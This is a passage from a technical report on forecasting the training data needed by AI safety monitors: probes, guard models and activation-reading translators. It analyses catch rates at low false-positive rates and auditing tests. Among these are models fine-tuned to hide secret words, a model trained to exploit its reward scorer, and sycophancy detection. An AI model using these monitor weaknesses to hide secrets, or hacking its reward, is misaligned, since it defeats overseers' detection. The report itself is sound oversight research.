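Converting AUROC into a share caught requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that harmless and harmful cases both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the harmful average is higher by d. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a standard deviation of √2, so

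AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A threshold 3.09 above the harmless average flags 0.1% of harmless cases and catches a share Φ(d − 3.09) of harmful ones. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33, which puts the threshold 0.76 above the average harmful score, and the monitor catches 22%. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to d = 3.29, and the monitor catches 58%.

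| AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Lowering the false-alarm target can greatly increase the amount of data a monitor needs. The invented probe with an error of 3.2/√n catches half the harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate once its AUROC reaches 0.95, which takes about 4,100 examples. To catch half at a 0.1% rate, it needs an AUROC of 0.986 and about 49,000 examples, twelve times as many. Catching 90% at 0.1% would take about 10 million. A probe whose error can't fall below 0.02 will catch at most 43% at 0.1%, however many examples the team adds.

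Small forecast errors also matter more when the false-alarm target is low. If a team forecasts an AUROC of 0.97 and is off by 0.02, the monitor could catch between 22% and 58% of harmful cases at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

The conversion relies on harmful and harmless scores having equal spread. If harmful scores have twice the standard deviation of harmless ones, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to catching 62% of harmful cases at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but if they have half the standard deviation, the same AUROC corresponds to catching only 0.6%. A team should therefore directly measure the share caught.

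AUROC and the share caught at a low false-positive rate can lead to different conclusions about whether more data helps. For Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty probes, adding negative examples barely raised AUROC when there were already 50 to 150 positive examples. But it raised the share caught at 1% false positives by 4.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.4-point gain with 1 to 10 positive examples.

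*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but at a fixed threshold it had a lower F1 score than LLaDA-Guard (82.8 versus 84.9). F1 combines the share of unsafe content caught with the share of flags that are correct.

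### Why most flags are still false

If a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 58 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags are false. At a 1% rate, it catches 83 harmful exchanges but flags about 10,000 harmless ones, and more than 99% of its flags are false.

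Catching more harmful cases does little to change this. Even if a monitor caught all 100, 91% of its flags would be false at a 0.1% false-positive rate. To make half its flags correct, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 would need a threshold so high that it caught only about 21 of the 100.

Adding a second stage to a monitor allows the first to have a higher false-positive rate. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a linear probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Under the equal-spread assumption, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 75% of harmful cases at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 22% at 0.1%. The first stage may therefore need far less training data than a probe used alone. But cases it misses never reach the second stage, so a team has to forecast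 the performance of the whole system.

### How many harmless test cases a low rate demands

If a monitor flags each harmless case independently with probability p, it flags none of n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this falls to 5% at n = 2,995. A team that sees no false alarms in about 3,000 harmless cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If it sees one false alarm, it needs about 4,700 cases to make the same claim, and if it sees two, about 6,300. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 cases with no false alarms.

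Good monitors often fail this test. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 cases.

Estimating a false-positive rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. The test sets of Wu and Wei each contain 18,000 harmless cases, so a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.1% should flag about 18 of them. A count of 18 is compatible with true rates from 0.06% to 0.16%. At a rate of 1%, the expected count is 180, and the range narrows to 0.86% to 1.15%. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

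These ranges assume that the cases are independent, but the 18,000 harmless cases in the prompt-injection test set are 1,800 requests, each placed in ten different documents or messages. A probe that wrongly flags a request in one of them may also flag it in several others, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 18,000 independent cases.

The difficulty of meeting a false-alarm target also depends on which harmless cases are used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it then refused 0.038% of production traffic. Their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately for "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and for other harmless prompts. Wu and Wei's harmless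 cases differ from harmful ones by only a few words, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate is probably harder to reach on them than on ordinary traffic.

### How test noise enters the learning curve

To measure one point on the curve, a team sorts the scores of its harmless test cases and places the threshold where it flags 0.1% of them. With 18,000 cases, the threshold is at about the 18th-highest score. A different sample would give a different threshold, so the true false-positive rate at the chosen threshold usually lies between 0.06% and 0.15%.

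This means the measured share caught can vary from 52% to 63% for the same probe with an AUROC of 0.99. On the curve with error 3.2/√n, true shares of 52% and 63% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% correspond to about 60,000 and 165,000 training examples. Noise in one threshold can therefore look like nearly a threefold difference in training data. With only 3,000 harmless test cases, the measured share would vary from about 40% to 68%.

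The sample of harmful test cases also adds noise to the measured share caught. With 18,000 cases, the standard error from this source is about 0.4 percentage points, much less than the 2.7 points from the threshold. With 50 cases, it is 7 points, and teams monitoring rare misconduct may have fewer than 50 harmful cases.

Averaging over repeated training runs does not remove this noise, because every run is scored on the same test set. When the same few unusual harmless cases score highest for every probe, the whole curve shifts in one direction and still looks smooth.

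Ordinary traffic can supply many more harmless cases without labels if harm is rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million unlabelled exchanges contain about 100 harmful ones. Placing the threshold at the 1,000th-highest score would set it slightly too high, so the monitor would miss some harmful exchanges it could otherwise catch, but its false-positive rate would stay below 0.1%. This estimate of the false-positive rate applies only to the kind of traffic sampled.

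A team could also forecast AUROC, which is less noisy because it uses every test case, and convert it to the share caught at the target false-alarm rate. The conversion requires an assumption about the spread of the scores, and that assumption can cause a larger error than the noise would have.

### Refitting the probe laws to miss rates

Wu and Wei tested whether the formulas they had fitted to probe error also describe the miss rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases a probe fails to flag. A probe that guesses at random misses 99% or 99.9% of harmful cases at these rates, so the curves start at 0.99 or 0.999 instead of 0.5. The fits covered four tasks on Qwen2.5 for the streaming probe and the truth task on all five model families for the last-token probe. The table gives the range of root-mean-square differences between the fitted and measured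 values.

| Probe | Miss rate at 1% false positives | Miss rate at 0.1% | Probe error, same measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 0.022 to 0.058 | 0.011 to 0.033 | 0.024 to 0.036 |
| Last-token | 0.021 to 0.043 | – | 0.015 to 0.027 |

The formulas thus fit miss rates about as closely as they fit probe error. The closer fit at a 0.1% false-alarm rate is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because many probes probably catch so little at that rate that their miss rate hardly changes. The best streaming probe for truth on Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.056 and, under the equal-spread assumption, would catch about 20% of false statements at that rate. Every miss rate on that task would then lie between 0.80 and 0.999, so a difference of 0.03 would be a sizeable part of the range.

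For a service with 100 harmful cases a day, a root-mean-square difference of 0.04 means the fitted number of catches is typically off by about four. That is accurate enough for many decisions about performance, but it can still leave the data requirement very uncertain. Suppose an invented monitor trained on n examples has a miss rate of 0.40 + 0.599/(1 + n/2,000) at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. It needs about 22,000 examples to reach a miss rate of 0.45. If the true curve is 0.04 lower everywhere, it needs about 11,000, and if the curve is 0.04 higher, it needs about 118,000.

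Wu and Wei fitted these curves to all the measurements at once. They did not use small training sets or small models to predict miss rates for larger ones, so the accuracy of such forecasts at a low false-positive rate is unknown.

### Learning curves of monitors that read text

Developers usually build a text monitor by fine-tuning a language model on labelled conversations. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of their synthetic training data and recorded the share of harmful cases caught at fixed false-positive rates, which is the measure that matters in deployment. This share rose substantially as the training set grew. In another experiment, which used a quarter of the training tokens, this share generally rose as they rewrote the examples in more ways, such as by translating or paraphrasing them. Some of the benefit of a larger dataset may therefore come from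 its variety.

A probe can stop improving before it has used all the data available to train a text monitor. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their labelled exchanges and found that more examples did not help. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe still did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as well as the larger one.

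Comparisons between published guard models give weaker evidence. *TRACE* (2026) compares two that started from the same model, Qwen3-8B. YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.80 million examples, had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million, on models' reasoning and their final answers. The two developers also used different data sources, labelling methods and training settings, so the amount of data may not explain the higher F1. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that adding training datasets improved the detection of harmful prompts, as did using a larger model. Adding a dataset changes both the number and the variety of examples, so it's unclear which of the two caused the improvement.

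The longest curves come from reward models, which give higher scores to replies that people prefer. They are not safety monitors, but developers train them in a similar way. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as labels. It used each pair only once, so the number of examples seen grew in proportion to the number of training steps. But each point on these curves is a stage of one training run, not a separately trained model.

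The table shows how test loss changed as the number of training pairs grew. The shape of the curve depended on the test and the size of the model.

| Type of test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed or irrelevant replies | Fell as a power law | Fell as a power law | Fell as a power law |
| Choosing replies that are verifiably correct | Did not improve | Fell slightly on some tests, rose on harder ones | Fell consistently |
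| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | Did not improve | Did not improve | Did not improve |

Wang and colleagues suspect that style preferences partly explain the third row. Some of the tests in that row favour long or heavily formatted replies, and the reward models relied less on style as their training data grew.

In a validation set from the same source as the training data, accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer was about 82% early on and stayed near that level. On pairs where they had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy began at 57% and rose slowly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The memorising learner with common and rare situations behaved similarly. An average over both groups of pairs would partly hide that only accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs was still improving.

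How much data the same 72B model appeared to need also depended on the test. Wang and colleagues had it choose the best of 256 replies to each prompt in two collections and scored its choices. Its choices were best after 600,000 training pairs on one collection but kept improving until 10 million on the other. Its scores on direct tests of its preferences levelled off at about 3 million.

The 72B model's training loss fell steadily with the logarithm of the data until about 12.6 million pairs, then suddenly dropped. A smooth formula fitted to the earlier losses would not have predicted the drop. Wang and colleagues interpret it as the model learning a more general way to represent preferences, though it happened in a single run.

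### What pretraining does to the early curve

Training a monitor on related data first can take it past the slow start of its learning curve. In *Libra*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a Chinese-language guard model on about 240,000 synthetic examples, then fine-tuned it on up to about 18,000 examples based on real harmful questions. With the smallest fine-tuning set, the model reached 82.5% accuracy, already close to the 87.5% it reached with the largest set. Without the first stage, accuracy with the smallest set was 67.5%, about what a monitor would score by flagging everything, because about two-thirds of the test cases were unsafe.

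The advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. In a separate comparison of training methods, the two-stage model scored 86.5% and a model that skipped the first stage scored 83.5%.

This yields more accuracy from each labelled example but leaves less of the curve from which to estimate its shape. When accuracy starts at 82.5% and ends at 87.5%, a one-point error in the plateau is a fifth of the total improvement. The starting level also needs measuring, because a language model can often do part of the task before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 74.3% on the same tests when Chen and colleagues only gave it instructions. A Hill curve that assumes guessing at zero examples would therefore start too low.

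A forecast also applies to only one kind of label. Using the largest amount of synthetic data instead of the smallest raised accuracy from 83.5% to 86.5%. Training the model to write an explanation after each label raised accuracy more, from 81.8% to 86.5%, without any additional conversations.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining on the forum votes by fine-tuning two 72B models, one with that pretraining and one without, on three smaller preference datasets. Each cell gives the accuracy without the pretraining, then with it.

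| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Flawed replies | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Safety, RewardBench | 92.0 → 93.5 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 92.1 → 92.0 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The forum training helped most with 7,000 pairs. On the test of flawed replies, 7,000 pairs with forum training worked better than 800,000 without it. The forum training made little difference on the two safety tests, probably because votes on technical questions contain little information about harm. The three datasets come from different sources, so each row only resembles a learning curve. The low harmlessness scores with 800,000 pairs may be due to what that dataset rewards rather than its size.

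### Where no extrapolation test exists

None of these studies of guard models, reward models and other fine-tuned text monitors fitted a curve to results from smaller training sets and checked its predictions on larger ones. They show that more data often helps, but not how accurately a team could forecast the amount it needs.

The closest test is the 2023 work on small text classifiers, which forecast accuracy to within about 0.9 percentage points on average. Those classifiers had no pretraining, and the tests did not cap false positives. On traffic that is almost entirely harmless, accuracy depends mostly on the false-positive rate, and an error of 0.9 points is nine times a false-positive limit of 0.1%.

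## What is known about the data needs of translators of activations?

Translators usually improve with more training examples, but few studies show by how much. The most detailed learning curve in these studies has six training-set sizes, with one training run at each. Translators' scores are also harder to interpret than a probe's error, because a translator can sometimes answer correctly without getting any information from the activations beyond what is already in the text.

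### Training on questions and answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the training data. An example might contain an instruction to imagine being a pirate, a user's question about the colour of the sky, and a reply in pirate style, followed by a question about how the assistant will speak and the answer "Like a pirate".

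The original model processes the text, and the researchers insert its activations from a middle layer into the copy's input, followed by the question. Training raises the probability the copy assigns to the right answer. The dataset had 16,732 training examples, each consisting of a set of activations, a question and its answer.

Activations from the instruction itself contain the answer almost explicitly. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only activations from the later text, which still carry traces of the instruction.

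Karvonen and colleagues, who call their translators activation oracles, combined this dataset with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and the task of predicting nearby words. Their million examples contained only about 65 million tokens, and training the translator for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten GPU-hours.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a translator that can explain the activations of a different model. An adapter converts each activation into input the translator can use. The translator first learns to reproduce the text behind an activation, then to answer questions about that text. Its 951,000 question-answer pairs cover only about 245,000 texts, so the pairs are not all independent examples.

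In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained translators to explain the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many directions, called features, each ideally standing for one concept. Each training example pairs a feature's direction with a short explanation of it from Neuronpedia, a public collection. The score is the share of new features for which the translator's explanation agrees with Neuronpedia's, as judged by a language model.

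### Training by reconstruction

For the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one training example is a single activation from ordinary text, with no answer attached. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations)/(mean squared distance of activations from their average).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

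Without preparation, the copy that describes activations wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising Gemma-3-27B's score from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours.

The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The curve plots the score against steps rather than examples, and each point is a stage of one run. The line must eventually flatten because the score can't exceed 1.

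### Scores at different training-set sizes

Pan and colleagues trained translators on a quarter, half and all of their data (roughly 4,200, 8,400 and 16,700 examples). More data lowered the loss on questions about 500 new instructions. Three sizes are too few to fit a power law with a floor and then test the fit.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares training sets of 200,000, 422,000, 750,000 and 951,000 question-answer pairs. Scores generally rose with size, and the largest set gave the best results overall. The paper graphs the results without stating the score at each size. The default translator, trained on all the data, scored 0.369 on BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning its answers are to the reference answers. This average over 1,500 test questions has a standard error of about 0.007, so small gains between sizes would be hard to detect. The largest set is also less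 than five times the size of the smallest.

Meng and colleagues give the fullest series, for layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B. The standard test has 1,000 features whose Neuronpedia explanations passed the same quality filter as the training data. The strict test has 1,000 that passed a tougher filter. The third test has 200 features that passed the tougher filter and come from the start of the autoencoder's list, the part that its training prioritises. The table gives the percentage of explanations that agreed.

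| Training pairs | Standard test | Strict test | Start of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 3,000 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| 6,000 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 24,000 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The first 1,500 pairs produced most of the improvement. After that, each doubling added about three points on average on the two larger tests, while the score for features at the start of the list soon levelled off. It is unclear how much further data would help, because the last doubling added only 1.3 points on the standard test, which suggests that the curve is flattening, but 5.5 points on the strict test, the largest gain since the first 1,500 pairs.

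For other models and layers, the series are shorter. These are the scores on the strict test, where a dash means there was no run at that size:

| Model size | Layer | 12,000 pairs | 24,000 pairs | 48,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7 | 14.6 | 14.7 | – |
| 1B | 17 | 8.6 | 8.0 | – |
| 1B | 22 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 4B | 9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | – |
| 4B | 22 | 20.6 | 24.4 | – |
| 4B | 29 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
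| 27B | 16 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| 27B | 40 | 37.1 | 43.9 | – |
| 27B | 53 | 20.2 | 24.5 | – |

Some scores barely changed, and others fell. For layer 7 of the 1B model, the score on the standard test fell from 19.6% to 17.6% when the data was doubled. These falls could be noise, because each score comes from one training run and a score near 15% on 1,000 features has a standard error of about one point.

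The choice of layer mattered more than the amount of data. For the 27B model, going from 12,000 to 48,000 pairs raised the score at layer 16 by 7 points. With 12,000 pairs, the score was 29 points higher at layer 16 than at layer 53. The features differ between layers, so part of the 29-point gap may come from some features being easier to explain.

### More examples or more kinds of task

Karvonen and colleagues added their three kinds of training task one after another. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the full mixture gave the best score. But each addition increased both the number and the variety of examples, so they separated the two on Qwen3-8B with three training sets:

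- 400,000 questions about instructions and classification
- 400,000 examples of all three kinds, 60% of them predicting nearby words
- 1 million examples of all three kinds

The mixed set of 400,000 examples did better than the narrower set on most measures, even though it contained far fewer questions with labelled answers. The mixed set of a million examples did best overall. Variety and quantity therefore both helped, but two sizes of the mixed set are too few to show the shape of the learning curve.

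The benefit also depended on the model. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then asked the translator about a person when the text contained only that person's name. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35% but was about the same with every training mixture.

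Changing the kind of data can improve a translator without adding more data. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained every translator on 50 million tokens and scored it on a set of tests where 0 is chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the *LatentQA* questions with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning raised the score to 0.310. Further changes, such as supplying activations from five layers at once, raised it to 0.435. A learning curve measured with the old data would not have predicted these gains.

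Poor coverage in the training data limits translators, as it does probes. In one experiment in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a translator trained only to classify and summarise texts had a BERTScore of 0.143 on questions about specific facts. Adding fact questions to the training data raised this to 0.361, and the score on the original tasks stayed at 0.314. Training on the fact questions in a separate, later round instead lowered the score on the original tasks to 0.195.

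### Why a rising score may not mean better reading

Nobody has a list of what an activation contains, so researchers score translators against substitutes, such as answers derived from the text. These substitutes can be wrong. For example, Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the translator of Meng and colleagues produced "forever". The translator's answer was arguably better, because "forever" was always the word with the highest activation in the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

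Scores based on similar wording can also reward false answers. In one example from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the source text was about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the translator's output described Lebanese security forces moving into a refugee camp. GPT-4.1-mini checked 50 answers to fact questions against the source texts and rated 70% as at least partly right about the topic but only 24% as at least partly right about the details.

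Bauer and colleagues report that the loss for predicting nearby words follows a very strong scaling law, but they warn that the translator may just be learning surface statistics of text. A team could therefore forecast this loss accurately and still not know whether the translator will detect deception.

The reconstruction score has a similar weakness. As it rose, the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translator became more informative on five tests, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training, so a team that wanted fewer false claims would have gained little from training for longer.

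More data sometimes made a translator worse. In a separate experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained translators to reproduce the preceding words, using 16,000 to 3 million sequences, and then fine-tuned them to answer questions. On one test, the translators trained on 2 million and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding words instead of answering the question.

A translator's score also depends on how the question is worded and which measure is used. Simple rewordings shifted these question-answering translators' scores by up to 10% in either direction. Bauer and colleagues found that the original activation oracle detected sycophancy with chance accuracy (0.50), because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its AUROC, computed from how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", was 0.83.

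### Could the answers come from the text alone?

An activation encodes much of the text that produced it, so a translator might recover that text and work out the answer from it. In that case, a monitor that reads the text directly would do the same job more simply.

Some evidence supports this worry. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier test by Li and colleagues, who also used invented people whose facts were missing from the text. In that test, translators trained in the *LatentQA* style did not do significantly better than chance. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on their translator's task, but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the translator. They ran this comparison early in the project and consider it too uncertain to be strong evidence.

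Removing the activations gives a weaker test. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a trained translator that received no activations still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions, so it had partly learned what answers to expect. It did far worse on facts and summaries than the translator that received activations, which shows that the latter wasn't just guessing from the question. But those facts were all in the text, so that translator could still have recovered the text first and answered from it.

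Bauer and colleagues also tested whether the translators' answers changed when the activations came from identical words in different contexts. Their improved translators did clearly better on this test, so they must have used more than the words at those positions, although the extra information could have been earlier text.

The best evidence against the worry comes from tests with secrets that appear nowhere in the text. The activation oracles identified 21% of the secret words in the Taboo test and answered 14% to 35% of the questions about invented people. The oracles started from the original model, which had never learned the secrets, so they must have got the secrets from the activations.

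Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, partly by having it read about a fictional Oxford study of such flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder from copies of that model, and its descriptions sometimes named the study even when the prompt was unrelated to it. This result is hard to interpret because the name could have come from what the translator had already learned in training, rather than from the activations it was describing.

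Translators can therefore read some information that is missing from the text, but in these tests they usually failed to. A learning curve averaged over all questions could rise just because the translator gets better at recovering text.

### Transfer to fine-tuned models

Auditors often already have a translator for a model when they want to examine a fine-tuned version of it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether training a new translator on the fine-tuned version works better than reusing the existing one. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five secret words, then trained a separate translator on each copy's activations.

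The new translators did worse than the translator for the original model. On copies that gave hints and had been trained only on the secret-word game, the original model's translator found the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for translators trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. All the translators did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between them were smaller.

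The secret was still detectable inside the translators that failed to report it. They probably learned to ignore it because it was present in all their training activations but hardly ever in the answers. Adding training data from the model under investigation can thus make a translator miss what an auditor is looking for.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but did not study it carefully.

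Translators can sometimes work on a different model without new labels. Meng and colleagues trained adapters on unlabelled text to convert smaller models' features into a form their 27B translator could use. With an adapter, the 27B translator scored 17.4% on the strict test for the 1B model, compared with 14.7% for a translator trained on 24,000 of that model's own pairs. For the 4B model, it scored 32.1%, compared with 39.4% for the model's own translator.

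### Forecasts for larger training sets

None of these translator studies fitted a learning curve to smaller training sets and tested it on larger ones. The series for layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B is just long enough for a rough check after the fact. The table compares the actual share of explanations that disagreed with Neuronpedia's at 48,000 pairs to the share predicted by a power law without a floor, fitted to the results at 1,500 to 12,000 pairs.

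| Test | Predicted score at 48,000 pairs | Measured score | Predicted pairs needed for the measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 52.3% | 36,000 |
| Strict | 52.9% | 56.1% | 130,000 |

The predicted scores are off by 1.3 and 3.2 points, but the forecasts of how many pairs are needed are a quarter too low and 2.7 times too high. As with probes and image classifiers, a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the predicted amount of data. These results come from only one model and one layer, and a formula with a floor would give different numbers.

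A proper test would fit a curve to results from at least five training-set sizes and predict the results at several larger ones, with the same mixture of tasks at every size. Each translator should train until its validation score stops improving, because a fixed number of steps repeats a small training set more often than a large one. The test would also need repeated runs, though a few may be enough for the loss. Five runs of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* at one size had an average loss of 1.843, with a standard deviation of only 0.0012.

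The hardest part would be building test cases with known answers that the text doesn't reveal, which in practice means training many models to hold different secrets. The Taboo test has 20 models with one secret word each. If a translator tends to get either all or none of a word's test cases right, a score of 21% has a standard error of about 9 points, which would hide most of the gains that more data might bring. At every training set size, the test should also include a model that sees the text in place of the activations, so that the forecast is of the translator's advantage over that model.

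## How should a team plan data collection around an uncertain forecast?

A team should buy labels in stages and measure the component after each batch. The forecast helps the team set a budget and avoid buying too many labels at once. If labels are cheap or a few dozen are enough, the team can skip the forecast and keep doubling the training set.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants a probe that flags requests for help with writing phishing messages, and each label costs $3. The team first sets a target of missing at most 20% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. It also sets aside 20,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful requests for testing. Of the harmful requests, 60% are plain and 40% are disguised as material for staff training. With this test set, a measured miss rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

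The team then labels 1,600 training examples with the same mix and trains probes on subsets of different sizes. It repeats the training at the smaller sizes, using a different subset each time.

| Labels | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 84% | 76% | 65% | 54% | 44% | 35% |

Next, the team hides the results at 800 and 1,600 labels and fits four formulas to the rest. It fits the power law only to the three largest remaining sizes, to leave out the slow start. The right answers in the next table are 35% and 1,600.

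| Formula | Predicted miss rate at 1,600 labels | Predicted labels for a miss rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Hill curve, free steepness | 36% | 1,800 |
| Power law | 39% | 2,400 |
| Hill curve, steepness 1 | 41% | 26,000 |
| Exponential | 47% | never reached |

The exponential fits the four visible results best, to within about 0.1 points, but predicts the hidden ones worst. The team drops it and refits the power law and the Hill curve with the hidden results included. The power law predicts that the probe will reach the target with 9,700 labels. The Hill curve did better in the test, but its fitted floor is 19.7%, so it predicts more than 100,000. The team reports a range from 9,700 to more than 100,000 labels and adds that the target may be out of reach.

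The team doubles the training set to 3,200 labels instead of buying 8,100 at once, and measures a miss rate of 26%, lower than either formula had predicted. Refitting both formulas again gives forecasts of 6,600 and 8,400 labels. The team doubles the set again, to 6,400, and measures a miss rate of 19%. On the curve used to invent these numbers, the true requirement is about 6,000 labels, so both of the original forecasts were too high. Buying 9,700 labels at the start would have cost $9,900 more.

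A measured miss rate of 19% leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the true rate is above 20%. In this case, more training labels are a better purchase than more test cases. About 1,300 more labels would lower the true miss rate to 18%, while doubling the test set would only reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points. If the team does test more, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that updates an estimate after each batch of test results and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough.

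### How large each batch should be

In 2022, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues simulated this kind of staged data collection on the vision tasks described earlier. Because most of their formulas underestimated how much data was needed, they added a correction factor, which raised the target score by a fixed number of points. They set the factor using CIFAR-10, a completed dataset, by increasing it until the simulated collection met every original target. They then used the same factor on the other tasks.

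With this correction and up to five rounds of data collection, the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root met every target with 1.03 to 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. With only one round, the correction could be very wasteful. On the road-mapping task, using the power law led to collecting as little as 58% of the data needed without the correction, and at least 25 times the data needed with it. For a probe, a correction factor can also push the target below the floor, so that no amount of data will reach it.

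A team that doubles its data each round does about as well as one that follows a forecast. The simulations started with 10% or 20% of each dataset, so at most four doublings would have met any target. The final dataset would always have been less than twice the minimum, because the previous round, with half as much data, had fallen short. A forecast is therefore worth using only if its error is less than a factor of two, unless each round is slow or expensive.

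Doubling ignores what it would cost to miss the target. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, included that cost. Suppose a team has q₀ examples, each new one costs c, and missing the target costs P. Let F(q) be the probability that q examples are enough. With one purchase left, the team should choose the total q that minimises

c·(q − q₀) + P·(1 − F(q)).

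One more example costs c and lowers the expected penalty by P·f(q), where f is the slope of F. The team should stop buying examples when these two amounts are equal. To estimate F, Mahmood and colleagues resampled the measured learning curve, fitted a formula to each resample, solved each formula for the amount of data required, and smoothed the resulting estimates.

Suppose the phishing team has 3,200 labels and can buy more only once. Its forecast of the total it needs is log-normal, with a median of 7,500 and an 80% chance of falling between 4,500 and 12,500. If missing the target costs $60,000, the team should buy enough to reach 11,400 labels, which leaves a 15% risk of falling short. If missing it costs $600,000, the team should buy enough to reach 18,000, which leaves a 1.4% risk. If the target may be unreachable with any amount of data, F, the probability that a given total is enough,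 levels off below 1, and buying more labels cannot remove the remaining risk.

With T rounds, the quantity to minimise is

c·Σ b_t·S(q_{t−1}) + P·S(q_T),

where b_t is the size of the batch planned for round t, q_t is the total after it, and S(q) = 1 − F(q) is the probability that q examples are too few. The team pays for each batch only if the earlier ones have fallen short, so it can afford to start with smaller batches.

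The table compares this method with buying the amount of data a power law predicts. The extra cost is the spending on new data above the minimum, averaged over the runs that met the target.

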